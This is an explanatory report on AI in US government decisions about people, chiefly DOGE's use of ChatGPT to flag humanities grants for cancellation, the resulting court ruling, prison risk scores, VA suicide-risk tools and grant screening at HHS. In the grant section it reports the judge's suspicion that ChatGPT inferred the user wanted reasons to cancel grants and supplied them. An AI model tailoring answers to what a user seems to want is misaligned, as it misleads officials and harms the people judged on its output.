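# AI in government decisions about people: grant screening, prison placement, crisis-line triage and their oversight

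## How an AI output becomes a government decision

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide which research grants to cancel, which prison should hold a new inmate, and which callers to a crisis line are in danger of suicide. In most of these uses, the software takes in a document, record or recording and produces either a flag, which is a yes-or-no mark for someone to act on, or a risk score, which is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to do or suffer something. An official then decides whether to act on that output.

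Much of what outsiders know about the American systems comes from the use case inventory, a list of AI uses that federal agencies, except the Pentagon and the intelligence services, must publish every year. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies (Government Executive, 2026). Sanders and Schneier (2026) complain in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* that a typical description is a single sentence, so the details tend to come from court records and outside studies, where any exist.

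### The three main cases

The grant case is the best documented. By March 2025, two employees of DOGE (the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting unit that President Trump set up in his executive office that year) were reviewing grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had made under President Biden. The NEH is the federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. The two employees were looking for projects connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), and they used ChatGPT for part of the search. In early April the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, to scholars, writers and research institutions. The federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, ruled the cancellations unlawful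 and permanently blocked the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. The Administration for Children and Families, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, does broadly similar screening, using tools from the data company Palantir to identify grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against DEI, according to FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*.

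The Federal Bureau of Prisons classifies people when they enter federal custody. Its *Inmate Security Designation and Custody Classification* (2006) says the purpose is to place each inmate in the most appropriate security level that also meets his or her program needs. A tool called BRAVO Classification is designed to predict which new arrivals are likely to break the rules. The prediction feeds into the security level, so a person could be sent to a stricter prison before breaking any prison rules. Published accounts disagree on whether the tool is running. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* describes it as in use, while Sanders and Schneier write that the bureau is still developing it.

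The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a crisis line for veterans and plans software that would analyse the sound and wording of calls for signs of imminent suicide risk. A mistake could mean a missed emergency or an unneeded welfare check. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) reports that the project is listed as "pre-deployment". The White House Office of Management and Budget, which sets the inventory's rules, defines this as the development or acquisition stage in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). A separate VA tool, REACH VET, has been running since 2017. It estimates suicide risk among veterans and identifies the 0.1 percent at highest estimated risk for extra help.

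### From a question to a consequence

Each of these systems begins with someone deciding what to look for, and that person has wide discretion. A prison service wants safe institutions, but a prisoner's file has no direct measure of safety, so the tool predicts misconduct, which in practice tends to mean what staff saw and wrote down. At the NEH the target was DEI, a term that Justin Fox, one of the two DOGE employees, never defined for ChatGPT. McMahon recounts testimony from Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, that the pair later made clear they were after any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

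Someone also has to choose the data. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh worked from short project descriptions in a spreadsheet, and did not open any of the grant applications or anything NEH staff had written when reviewing them. According to Sanders and Schneier, the crisis-line project would instead add information from outside databases to what the caller says. If so, two callers who said the same words could get different scores.

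The model then turns the data into an output, and discretion passes to whoever built or configured the model, who may well be a contractor. A yes-or-no output is easy to act on but hides how close the case was, while a score keeps that information but requires someone to choose a cutoff.

That line is the threshold, the score above which an agency treats a case differently. REACH VET flags the one veteran in every thousand with the highest score. Because this cut-off is based on rank, the program flags roughly the same number of people whether veterans as a whole are doing better or worse, which suits an agency that can only follow up with a limited number. A cut-off at a fixed level of risk would flag more people in a bad year. Where the output is only a yes or no, the wording of the question sets the threshold. Fox asked ChatGPT whether each project related "at all" to DEI, which set a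 very low one. Outsiders can rarely see this step. The inventory fields that OMB prescribes cover a system's outputs, its data and (for some systems) whether the agency has tested it, but not where the threshold is or how often the output is wrong.

An official then acts on the output or does not. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, a responder on the veterans' line today assesses the caller's risk and asks a supervisor for guidance if necessary. When there is imminent danger that the responder cannot reduce, the responder works with colleagues to arrange an emergency response or welfare check. The effect of a flag from the new software would depend heavily on whether it reached the responder during the call or someone else the following week. The VA's stated aims, to identify imminent risk and to evaluate how well interventions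 work, are compatible with either. Prison officials can override a score on formal grounds and place someone above or below the level it indicates.

In its April 2025 memorandum on agency AI, OMB counts the risks of a tool that "merely informs" a decision as well as those of a tool that makes it. OMB also acknowledges that the people involved may not know how much the output influenced them.

Finally, the person affected may learn of the decision and object. The grantees at least got termination notices, though McMahon describes the notices as materially identical. A prisoner knows where he has been placed but may not know that a score contributed to the decision. A veteran whom REACH VET ranks just below the cut-off receives no notice, so she cannot contest the ranking. The OMB memorandum requires agencies to offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", but only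 for "high-impact" AI. This federal label covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

### Keyword lists, risk scores and language models

The simplest tool in these cases is a keyword search. Someone writes a list of words and the computer marks every text that contains one. Fox had such a list, which he labelled "Detection Codes", before his first meeting with the NEH's leaders. It included "Tribal", "Citizenship" and "Melting Pot". A keyword search is easy to check because anyone can read the list and see what it will mark. But it can't distinguish between meanings, so a search for "native" marks studies of native speakers as well as studies of Native Americans.

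Analysts build a statistical risk score from the records of people whose outcomes they already know, such as prisoners who did or did not break rules in their first year. They calculate how strongly each recorded factor, for example age or earlier violence, is associated with that outcome, and use the results as weights. In the basic version, a computer scores a new arrival by multiplying each factor by its weight, adding up the products and converting the total into a probability or a category. The same record always gets the same score unless someone changes the weights. Analysts can also compare the scores with what people went on to do. This is called validation when the cases were not used to build the tool.

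A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that replies to written instructions using patterns in the text it was trained on. It doesn't need a word list or a table of weights, so a user can set it a new task very quickly (Fox needed only a couple of sentences). It can also handle paraphrases that a keyword list would miss. But if the instruction leaves a term undefined, the model takes its meaning from the training text, and the user has not chosen that meaning and may not know it. Fox conceded that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted "DEI". The model may also give a reason for its answer, but that reason is generated text too, so it is weak evidence of what produced the "yes".

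The VA's suicide-prevention tools belong with the risk scores. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025) describes them as machine-learning algorithms that work behind the scenes, unlike chatbots that talk with veterans.

Prison systems have used statistics to classify inmates for decades, as Sanders and Schneier point out, but a weighted sum of risk factors is now in the same AI inventory as ChatGPT because of the legal definition the inventory uses. That definition comes from the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2019, and OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) sets out the wording. It covers, among other things, any artificial system that "can learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets". OMB adds that no system is too simple to qualify, but it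 excludes systems whose behaviour comes only from rules that humans wrote. A points table would therefore seem to count as AI if a computer had worked out the points from past cases, but not if officials had filled them in by hand. Fox's keyword list, which could lose a grantee just as much money, was not AI on the same reading.

### Counting mistakes

All of these tools make errors, and there are standard terms for describing them. Suppose a crisis line receives 100 calls, and in 10 of them the caller is in real danger. The base rate, which is how common the outcome is in the whole group, is 10 percent. The software flags 26 of the calls, as follows.

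| | Danger present | Danger absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 18 (false positives) | 26 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives) | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A false positive is a flagged case in which the thing the system looks for is absent, and a false negative is an unflagged case in which it is present. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 72 of 90, which is also 80 percent. A responder looking at a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 8 of 26, or about 31 percent. A salesman could truthfully say that this software gets 80 percent of calls right even though more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

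Another measure, AUC (short for "area under the curve"), applies to the scores before anyone sets a threshold. Pairing each of the 10 true cases with each of the 90 others gives 900 pairs. AUC is the share of pairs in which the true case has the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. AUC is useful for comparing tools, but because it involves no threshold, an agency cannot use it to determine how many callers a particular threshold would miss.

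The arithmetic works only if someone can find out which cases were true, and how feasible that is differs a good deal across the three main uses. Prisons have disciplinary records to check against, though the records are imperfect. With suicide risk, a successful intervention prevents the event that would have shown the flag to be right. No later event shows whether a book project "relates to DEI", so to calculate an error rate for the grant review, somebody would first have to write down a definition and have people apply it by hand to a sample of projects. Fox gave ChatGPT no such definition against which its answers could be checked.

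### Policy, measurement and procedure

People arguing about these systems often mix up three separate questions: whether the policy is right, whether the tool measures what the agency says it measures, and whether the procedure is fair to the person affected.

Jacob Hoffman-Andrews, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised two kinds of objection to prediction in prisons when he spoke to FedScoop. He warned that AI is very good at finding variables that stand in for the ones it has been told to ignore, and so at becoming biased. That claim is about measurement, so a validation study could in principle support or refute it. He also called the whole idea of predicting whether somebody will commit a crime "fundamentally problematic". No study could settle that objection, because it is about the policy and would stand even if the predictions were excellent.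 The *New Mexico Corrections Department (NMCD) External Classification Validation Study* addresses only measurement. It argues that misconduct is costly and predicts reoffending, so prison systems need to check whether their classification tools really separate prisoners by their risk of misconduct.

Sanders and Schneier suggest that unease about the health department's grant screening is mostly unease about the policy behind it, since few people object to agencies following executive orders. They have a point, but the humanities case shows that a court can object to both policy and procedure while treating the tool's accuracy as a minor issue. McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE officials had no legal authority to make them. A perfectly accurate classifier would not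 have given the officials that authority. It probably would not have fixed the free speech violation either, because it would still have sorted grants by viewpoint.

In the crisis-line case, by contrast, hardly anyone opposes the aim of reaching veterans before they harm themselves, so most of the disagreement is about whether the software can detect the risk and how the VA would use it. A caller might share the aim and trust the score but still object to software monitoring her call without her knowledge.

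## The ChatGPT review that ended 1,400 humanities grants

The NEH ordinarily takes a long time to award a grant. Panels of experts read the applications, staff make recommendations, a council of private citizens reviews them, and the agency's chair makes the final choice. McMahon notes in her opinion of 7 May 2026 that chairs followed the council more than 90 percent of the time. The agency rarely cancelled a grant after awarding it. Wolfson, who had worked there for roughly two decades, could recall only a couple of cases, in which the grantee had broken the grant's terms. DOGE sent out its 1,400-odd termination notices in three days, from 1 to 3 April 2025.

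### From staff ratings to a question for ChatGPT

The review began inside the NEH, before DOGE arrived. When President Trump took office in January 2025, he ordered agencies to end funding for DEI, "environmental justice" and "gender ideology" as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the awards made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to those subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A". Nobody cancelled any grants at this stage, but Michael McDonald, then the acting chair, testified that the ratings were meant to identify grants for possible termination.

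Fox and Cavanaugh first met the agency's leaders on 12 March. Neither had worked in government before that year, and neither had run a grant program or judged a humanities project. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for the words on his "Detection Codes" list, which also included "BIPOC" (Black, Indigenous and people of color), "Equality" and "Gay". He sorted the matching grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective. One of the "craziest" grants was for a book about activism over HIV and AIDS in American prisons.

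The next day Wolfson sent the two men the staff ratings. They kept the staff's flags, and Fox then searched for more grants to flag among those marked "N/A", which people who knew the program had already cleared. A second screen of this kind can add flags but not remove them. Fox testified that he wanted to isolate additional grants to terminate.

For this search, Fox submitted each short description to ChatGPT with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a factual answer in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no and then giving a brief explanation. The American Council of Learned Societies, a federation of scholarly associations, is the lead plaintiff and has published a list of the exhibits. According to ACLS (2026), the prompt also said to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". Both phrases appear in answers that McMahon quotes,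 one of which runs to nearly 180 characters. Either ChatGPT did not follow its instructions or Fox used more than one version of the prompt. He copied the explanations into his lists word for word.

Fox's spreadsheet describes 1,162 grants, in rows 2 to 1,163, and ACLS gives the same total. The figure of 1,163 that sometimes appears probably includes the header row. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that DOGE marked as DEI and terminated on that basis. She gives no percentage, but 1,057 is 91 percent of 1,162, not the 97 percent reported in the press. The 91 percent is only a rough guide to how often ChatGPT answered yes, because the 1,057 grants come from merged lists that also included grants NEH staff had flagged.

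The staff ratings are the closest thing to a benchmark for ChatGPT's answers. By that standard, every "yes" it gave to a grant the staff had rated "N/A" was a false positive. This may give the staff too much credit, since they were also working quickly from a vague instruction, but they at least knew the grants.

### Where the flags went wrong

"How the City Became Plastic" was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. When asked whether the project related to DEI, ChatGPT answered yes, explaining that the industry had influenced municipal officials in favour of plastics and adding the tag "#DEI". The answer was wrong, and anyone who had read the explanation could have caught the error. The breadth of the question didn't cause it, because the explanation doesn't connect the project with DEI even loosely.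 Nor did the lack of a full application, because the description Fox supplied was accurate and gave a fair idea of the project.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the series of requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. Running the same descriptions again with a neutral question and a written definition could test this guess. ChatGPT sometimes answered no, so it was not agreeing to everything.

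The project on ancient Jewish texts was flagged for a different reason. Scholars planned to use multispectral imaging, which photographs a page under many wavelengths of light, to recover damaged writings attributed to Moses, such as the Book of Jubilees. According to the description, the work would offer insight into Jewish thought of two thousand years ago, and ChatGPT classified the mention of Jewish thought as DEI. Whether this was a mistake depends on the definition of "DEI", which Fox had not given ChatGPT. When a lawyer asked in his deposition how he decided what counted as a minority, he answered, "Inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender". By that standard the flag was correct, but most of the humanities could be correctly flagged too. If Fox had written the definition down in March, someone at the NEH could have pointed out how broad it was before the notices went out.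 The undefined term caused the problem, and the words "at all" made it worse by turning a passing mention into a yes.

Another grant would have paid to digitise mid-twentieth-century African-American newspapers from Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area for a national collection. ChatGPT labelled the project DEI on the grounds that it "contributes to inclusivity by preserving and sharing underrepresented voices". McDonald testified that he did not think this grant involved DEI, but ChatGPT's answer to Fox's question was hardly absurd, and a better model might well have given the same one. The problem was the criterion. When Congress set out the NEH's purposes, it told the agency to support work reflecting the country's diverse heritage, including the culture of minority communities, and Fox was using that as a reason to cancel grants.

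Some errors look more like those of a keyword search. A whaling museum wanted an "inclusive" exhibit around a full-size whale skeleton, meaning one that suited all its visitors, and ChatGPT matched the word to DEI. The application might have helped here, since it would have shown what the museum planned to do, but Cavanaugh defended the spreadsheet summary as a thorough description of what each grant was about.

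### From the spreadsheet to the termination notices

Fox next combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings. According to ACLS, he marked every grant that staff had flagged as involving DEI. The staff had rated grants on a scale, so if he counted "low" ratings as flags, grants with weak and strong connections to DEI got the same mark. The final lists had a yes-or-no column and another headed "DEI Rationale". Fox did not tell McDonald that ChatGPT had written many of the rationales.

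McDonald noticed that some of the rationales made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that DOGE should let funding continue where the rationale made clear there was no DEI component, but he conceded, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The day before, Fox had told him that they were under "pressure from the top". No such pressure had come from the White House, and Cavanaugh later testified under oath that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

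Fox sent the notices himself, from an email address outside the NEH. They carried McDonald's name, but McDonald testified that he had not typed it and presumed that DOGE had. DOGE staff wrote in one version of the letter that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although nobody had checked whether any grantee had broken them. Neither DEI nor ChatGPT appeared in the letter, so a grantee would not have known there was a flag to dispute.

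A "No" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and spared about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Only 1,057 of the cancelled grants were marked as DEI, so DOGE cancelled roughly 400 without that mark. McDonald explained that the aim was a "clean slate" after the Biden years. The AI review therefore probably changed the outcome for fewer than 1,057 grants. It did produce written reasons very quickly for cancelling grants that DOGE was mostly going to cancel anyway.

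### How the AI use came to light

When people sue over a federal agency's decision, the court normally judges that decision on the administrative record, the file of documents that the decision-makers considered. The agency compiles this file itself. For the NEH terminations, the government produced 27 documents, all generated by the NEH. They contained nothing about who had selected the grants, the criteria used, the keyword search or ChatGPT.

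In July 2025, with little more evidence than this, McMahon issued a preliminary ruling. She described the notices as "purportedly signed" by McDonald (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), so she already had doubts about who was behind them. She found that the grantees would probably win on free speech but had not yet shown that DOGE had probably exceeded its legal powers.

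McMahon later ruled that the 27 documents were not the whole record, ordered the government to complete it, and allowed discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, including the first it had produced on the keyword screening and the use of ChatGPT. She concluded that the government had not searched in good faith and had misrepresented the 27 documents to the court as the complete record. Lawyers for the scholarly associations questioned Cavanaugh, Fox, Wolfson and McDonald on video in January 2026. In March, McMahon allowed the associations to repost the videos of the DOGE staff online because they showed public officials acting in their official roles, according to Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al*.

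Discovery changed the outcome of the case. The finding that DOGE had no authority over the grants depended on evidence that Fox and Cavanaugh had overruled McDonald, and the 27 documents contained no such evidence. The plaintiffs added their equal protection claims only after they had seen how Fox searched. Without discovery, they might still have won on free speech, but they probably would not have known that a chatbot had been involved.

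Some of the evidence may be permanently lost. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The plaintiffs asked for sanctions over the lost messages. McMahon criticised the officials' record-keeping but denied the request, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the case.

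### Why the government lost

The government argued that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald made the final decisions. This defence mattered because Congress gave the power to make grants to the NEH's chair, acting with the council's advice, and gave DOGE no power over them. McMahon found that the emails and testimony supported only one conclusion, that DOGE had made the decisions, and called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf". The government had also weakened its case by telling the Supreme Court, in a separate case about access to records, that DOGE's authority was purely advisory, which would mean DOGE could not cancel a grant.

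The central free-speech issue is viewpoint discrimination, meaning government action that burdens speech because of the opinion it expresses. A government can choose its own message and pay others to deliver it, but McMahon held that NEH grants are different because they pay for scholars' own speech. Grantees can hold the copyright in their work, and the NEH requires a disclaimer that the views in it are not necessarily the agency's. In such a program, officials may not take money away because they dislike an opinion. McMahon held that DEI is a viewpoint, namely that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable, and that DOGE had cancelled grants because they seemed to express it.

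The prompt exposes a gap in this argument. Fox asked whether a project related to DEI, not whether it favoured DEI, so ChatGPT should have answered yes even for a book attacking diversity programs. One could therefore say that DOGE sorted grants by subject, and funders have to choose between subjects all the time. McMahon responded by looking at the purpose of the search, which she thought could only be to find disfavoured views. DOGE's announcement on X that future NEH grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes" gives her view some support.

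It also didn't matter to her that many of the flags were wrong. She cited *Heffernan v. City of Paterson*, a 2016 Supreme Court case about a police officer whose superiors demoted him because they wrongly believed he was supporting a candidate for mayor. He could sue despite their mistake. The same reasoning applies to the whaling museum, which lost its grant because officials wrongly thought it expressed a disfavoured idea.

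The free speech ruling also covered the roughly 400 grants not marked as DEI. McMahon held that DOGE had targeted them for their association with the Biden administration, and that the government may not withdraw a benefit because it links the recipient with a political opponent.

The equal protection ruling depends most directly on ChatGPT's answers. Government decisions based on race, ethnicity or religion must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a method closely fitted to it. (The test for sex is a little less severe.) McMahon found hundreds of rationales that rested only on a project's connection with a particular race, gender or other protected trait. The clearest comparison is between two grants for veterans. ChatGPT classified a grant for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences as DEI, but not one for veterans and others in West Texas to discuss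 war literature, because it "focuses on veterans". Fox endorsed the reasoning when lawyers questioned him, agreeing that a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people in the years after the Civil War, was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

The government replied that it had not classified anyone by a protected characteristic and that it aimed to reward merit and save money. Its stated aims are a weak defense because nobody at DOGE had assessed any project's merit. The argument about classification deserves more attention than McMahon gave it. Equal protection law mostly concerns how government treats people, but Fox's searches sorted projects by topic, and a historian of any race can write about the Colfax Massacre. An appeals court could accept every fact in the opinion and still doubt its equal protection reasoning.

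### Whose classification was it?

The government also suggested that if grants had been sorted by viewpoint, the sorting was done by ChatGPT. It said Fox had used the tool only to bring out the context in the grant descriptions and to inform the rationales. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

McMahon sharply rejected this argument, comparing it to that of lawyers who file briefs full of invented citations and then blame the software. She reasoned that because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". The government produced no example of Fox reading a rationale, disagreeing with it and sparing the grant. Fox had also done nothing to ensure that the way ChatGPT identified DEI would not discriminate by race. McMahon held that when a government adopts AI classifications as part of an official action,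 they become its own for constitutional purposes.

It is hard to see how McMahon could have decided otherwise. An agency that could disown the reasons its software generated would have an incentive to use software whenever its real reasons were illegal. But the facts made this case easy, because the government adopted the software's output wholesale and Fox defended the results under oath. If an official had read each file, rejected a third of the flags and written her own reasons for the rest, the decisions would still have been the government's, but a court would have had to work out whether a biased flag had influenced a reason that looked sound. Research on how people check machine output suggests that such influence is common, but McMahon did not need to decide how to deal with it.

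McMahon also left undecided a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. That claim would have been the natural place to ask whether a one-line question to a chatbot is a rational way to review a grant. She made her opinion of the method clear, but her ruling does not settle whether an agency could review grants by asking ChatGPT a lawful question just as carelessly.

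### The argument that an administration may choose what to fund

Elections are supposed to change what a government pays for. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning but refuse to fund programs that included abortion. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), it upheld a law that required the NEH's sister agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants. On this view, a president who campaigned against DEI and then stopped paying for it did what voters had asked, and it does not matter whether he used a chatbot or clerks to find the grants.

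McMahon accepted a good part of this. She wrote that a new administration may prefer other kinds of scholarship in future awards, as long as it stays within the NEH's statute and the Constitution. She objected to the government taking back grants it had already awarded, under a rule that Congress never passed and that went against what Congress had said it wanted. In *Rust*, by contrast, Congress itself had written the restriction. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves an administration a lot of freedom over future awards. A properly appointed chair who declined new applications because they did not fit the administration's priorities would avoid the problem of DOGE's authority, and the free speech question would be harder to decide. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Boston, has a case on almost that question, about the arts endowment's funding rules on "gender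 ideology". The National Coalition Against Censorship's *Clear as Mud* (2026) describes the brief that a group of writers' organisations filed against those rules.

Other judges may be less receptive than McMahon. In November 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, heard arguments from an Illinois nonprofit that wants to block cuts to its education grants. Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts* reports that the judges appeared sceptical, questioning whether the cuts amounted to viewpoint discrimination and whether the nonprofit had ruled out future spending on DEI. Their questions are not a ruling, and the facts differ from those of the NEH case. Of the two doubts, only the one about viewpoint discrimination would carry over to that case.

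The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, has leaned the other way. McMahon relied on that court's decision in *Thakur v. Trump*, which concerned University of California researchers, some of whom had lost grants after agencies searched for keywords. CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants* reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about two agencies' attempts to cancel DEI-related grants at the same university. This is apparently the same dispute. A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so appeals courts can keep disagreeing.

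The government's other main defence is jurisdictional. The Tucker Act sends contract claims for money against the United States to a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims, and the government argues that claims over cancelled grants are contract claims. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 supported this argument, at least for claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Authors Guild's lawyers conceded that those orders seemed to rule theirs out. McMahon held that constitutional claims are different. The specialist court cannot hear most of them or order an agency to reverse a decision, so sending the grantees there would have left them with nowhere to bring their case. Harvard Magazine's *Trump Administration Asks Appeals Court to Restore Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that government lawyers made the same jurisdictional argument in October 2026 in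 their appeal over Harvard's research funding. If the argument succeeds there or in a similar case, rulings like McMahon's could be overturned without any appeals court deciding whether the terminations were constitutional.

### Where the case stands

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and tell every affected grantee about her ruling. She also barred it from cancelling the same grants again on the same or similar grounds, but she did not order it to pay. Grantees may need to file a separate suit in the Court of Federal Claims to enforce a right to the money. It may come too late to help much for a scholar who took a year's unpaid leave in 2025 to write a book.

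In 2025 McMahon dismissed the plaintiffs' claims about the wider dismantling of the NEH, and the scholarly associations appealed to the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, on 1 August. The court refused to speed up the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The appeal concerns closed offices and discontinued programs rather than the cancelled grants, and the court scheduled oral argument for 29 May 2026, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026). It is unclear whether the government has appealed against the May judgment. It ordinarily has 60 days to appeal, so the deadline would have been in July 2026.

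## Screening grant applications as routine

The humanities review was a one-time check of grants that scholars already held. Other agencies routinely use AI when choosing whom to fund, so a flag can count against an application before any grant is awarded. This is much harder for outsiders to detect, because most applications fail anyway and a rejection that began with a flag looks the same as one that began with a bad review.

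Funders have a practical reason to want help. The Research on Research Institute found that applications to 12 funders around the world rose by an average of 57 percent between 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, applications have grown by more than 80 percent in seven years while the number of grants has halved, as Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports. An application's chance of success has therefore fallen by more than 70 percent. Chatbots can't explain all of that, since part of the rise probably came before them, but they have made proposals easier to write without making them easier to read properly.

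### Two companies' tools at the health department

The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), an agency of the US health department (HHS), funds services including Head Start preschools, foster care and domestic violence shelters. It screens grants to check them against the January 2025 orders on DEI and "gender ideology", rather than to cope with the volume of applications.

HHS describes its AI inventory as a way to ensure transparency and accountability. The 2025 edition names only Palantir for ACF's search for job descriptions that may need rewording to match the orders. For the review of new grant applications and existing awards, it names both Palantir and Credal AI, a smaller company whose software lets staff build tools on top of large language models. The grant review uses the files applicants submit to produce initial flags and priorities for discussion. These go to ACF's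 program office, where staff carry out the final review.

As described, this process is better than the NEH's, because the software reads applications rather than one-paragraph summaries and the people who make the final check know the programs. But the two orders are awkward to screen against. The order on gender ideology at least defines that term, but the one on DEI doesn't define DEI, so somebody at ACF or at a contractor had to decide what the software should look for or leave that to the model, as Fox did.

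ACF's work makes this harder than it would be at an engineering agency. An application to run a domestic violence shelter has to mention women, and Congress created some of ACF's programs for particular groups, such as Native Americans. A tool that reacts to any mention of sex or ethnicity would flag a large share of ordinary applications.

HHS has not published the prompts, the share of applications that the tools flag, any error rate, or the number of applicants who lost money because of a flag. The most useful figure would probably be how often the program office rejects a flag. If it almost never does, either the tool is very good or the final review is a formality, and checking a sample of the files would show which. If it rejects half of them, the review is more than a formality, but the software's usefulness would be open to question.

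### What Credal's privacy assessment covers

HHS has published a much longer document about Credal, a *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) signed on 21 April. According to the assessment, ACF employees use Credal to build assistants, which the company calls "agents", for jobs such as summarising meeting notes. The language models come through the agency's subscriptions with Microsoft and Amazon, on terms that bar the use of ACF's data for training.

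One of the assessment's two worked examples is an assistant for managing grants. An employee gives the agent access to applications stored in Box, the agency's online file store, and asks it questions. With some connected systems, the employee picks the files. With others, Credal can search everything the employee is allowed to open and retrieve what seems most relevant to the question. This second method could distort screening. If someone asks whether an application concerns diversity and the software retrieves the passages most related to diversity, the model receives text in which the topic is far more prominent than in the full application. There is no public information on whether ACF's screen works this way.

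Employees can also set up agents to update records in some of the connected systems. An agent could in principle add a flag to a file without a person typing it, and a later reader could easily mistake the flag for a colleague's judgement.

Credal does not directly notify people whose details appear in grant applications or offer them a direct opt-out. According to the assessment, both are the responsibility of the system that held the document first. Box and SharePoint, for example, notify their users. But a charity applying for a grant is not normally a user of ACF's internal file store. ACF could still tell applicants about the AI, most sensibly in a funding announcement or on the application form.

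People can complain if they believe the agency has misused their personal information or holds incorrect information about them. This would help someone whose taxpayer number is out of date. It is a poor fit for an organisation that thinks an agent misread its program, since a flag on a proposal isn't really personal information about anybody. The assessment's accuracy measures have the same limit. Credal synchronises its data with the original systems every day, which keeps phone numbers correct but does not affect whether a flag is right.

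In the April version, ACF removed an earlier statement that it keeps audit logs permanently, because it has adopted shorter retention periods. It stores employees' prompts only "for a set period of time". The plaintiffs in the humanities case learned of Fox's question to ChatGPT because the prompt still existed when a judge ordered the government to hand over its records. An ACF applicant who first suspects two years later that their application was flagged might find that the prompt has been deleted.

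### The keyword searches in *Thakur v. Trump*

The federal science agencies used a cruder method, keyword screening, on grants they had already made. They admitted this in signed court filings in July 2026, after terminating more than a thousand research grants worth nearly $2 billion at the University of California, according to the Associated Press' *White House admits it used keywords related to diversity, gender and COVID-19* (2026). The keywords related to diversity, gender, COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy.

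A keyword search can identify a grant's subject but not its viewpoint. A search for "vaccine hesitancy" will return both a study of how to persuade reluctant parents and one arguing that their doubts are reasonable. This revives the dispute from the NEH case over whether officials sorted grants by subject or by viewpoint. The researchers' lawyers say the filings show that the agencies applied what the lawyers call "general criteria" instead of assessing grants one by one, and that no termination was based on a grantee breaking the terms. The Justice Department did not respond when CalMatters, a California news site, asked in July whether it accepted these conclusions.

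The researchers argue that the mass searches violated the First Amendment. They also make two constitutional claims that do not depend on the keyword searches or their accuracy. One is that the Department of Energy cancelled 283 grants in states that voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 but kept hundreds in Republican states. The other is that the agencies did not spend the money as Congress required.

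Judge Rita Lin had already ordered the agencies to restore grants while the case went on. After the admission, the researchers asked her to rule for them without a trial, and the court scheduled a hearing for 20 October 2026. If she agrees that mass keyword screening is unconstitutional, her reasoning could also apply to screens like ACF's, at least where they affect existing awards. Applying it to new applications would be harder, for the reasons that came up over the NEH.

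### The British call in which AI rejected half the applicants

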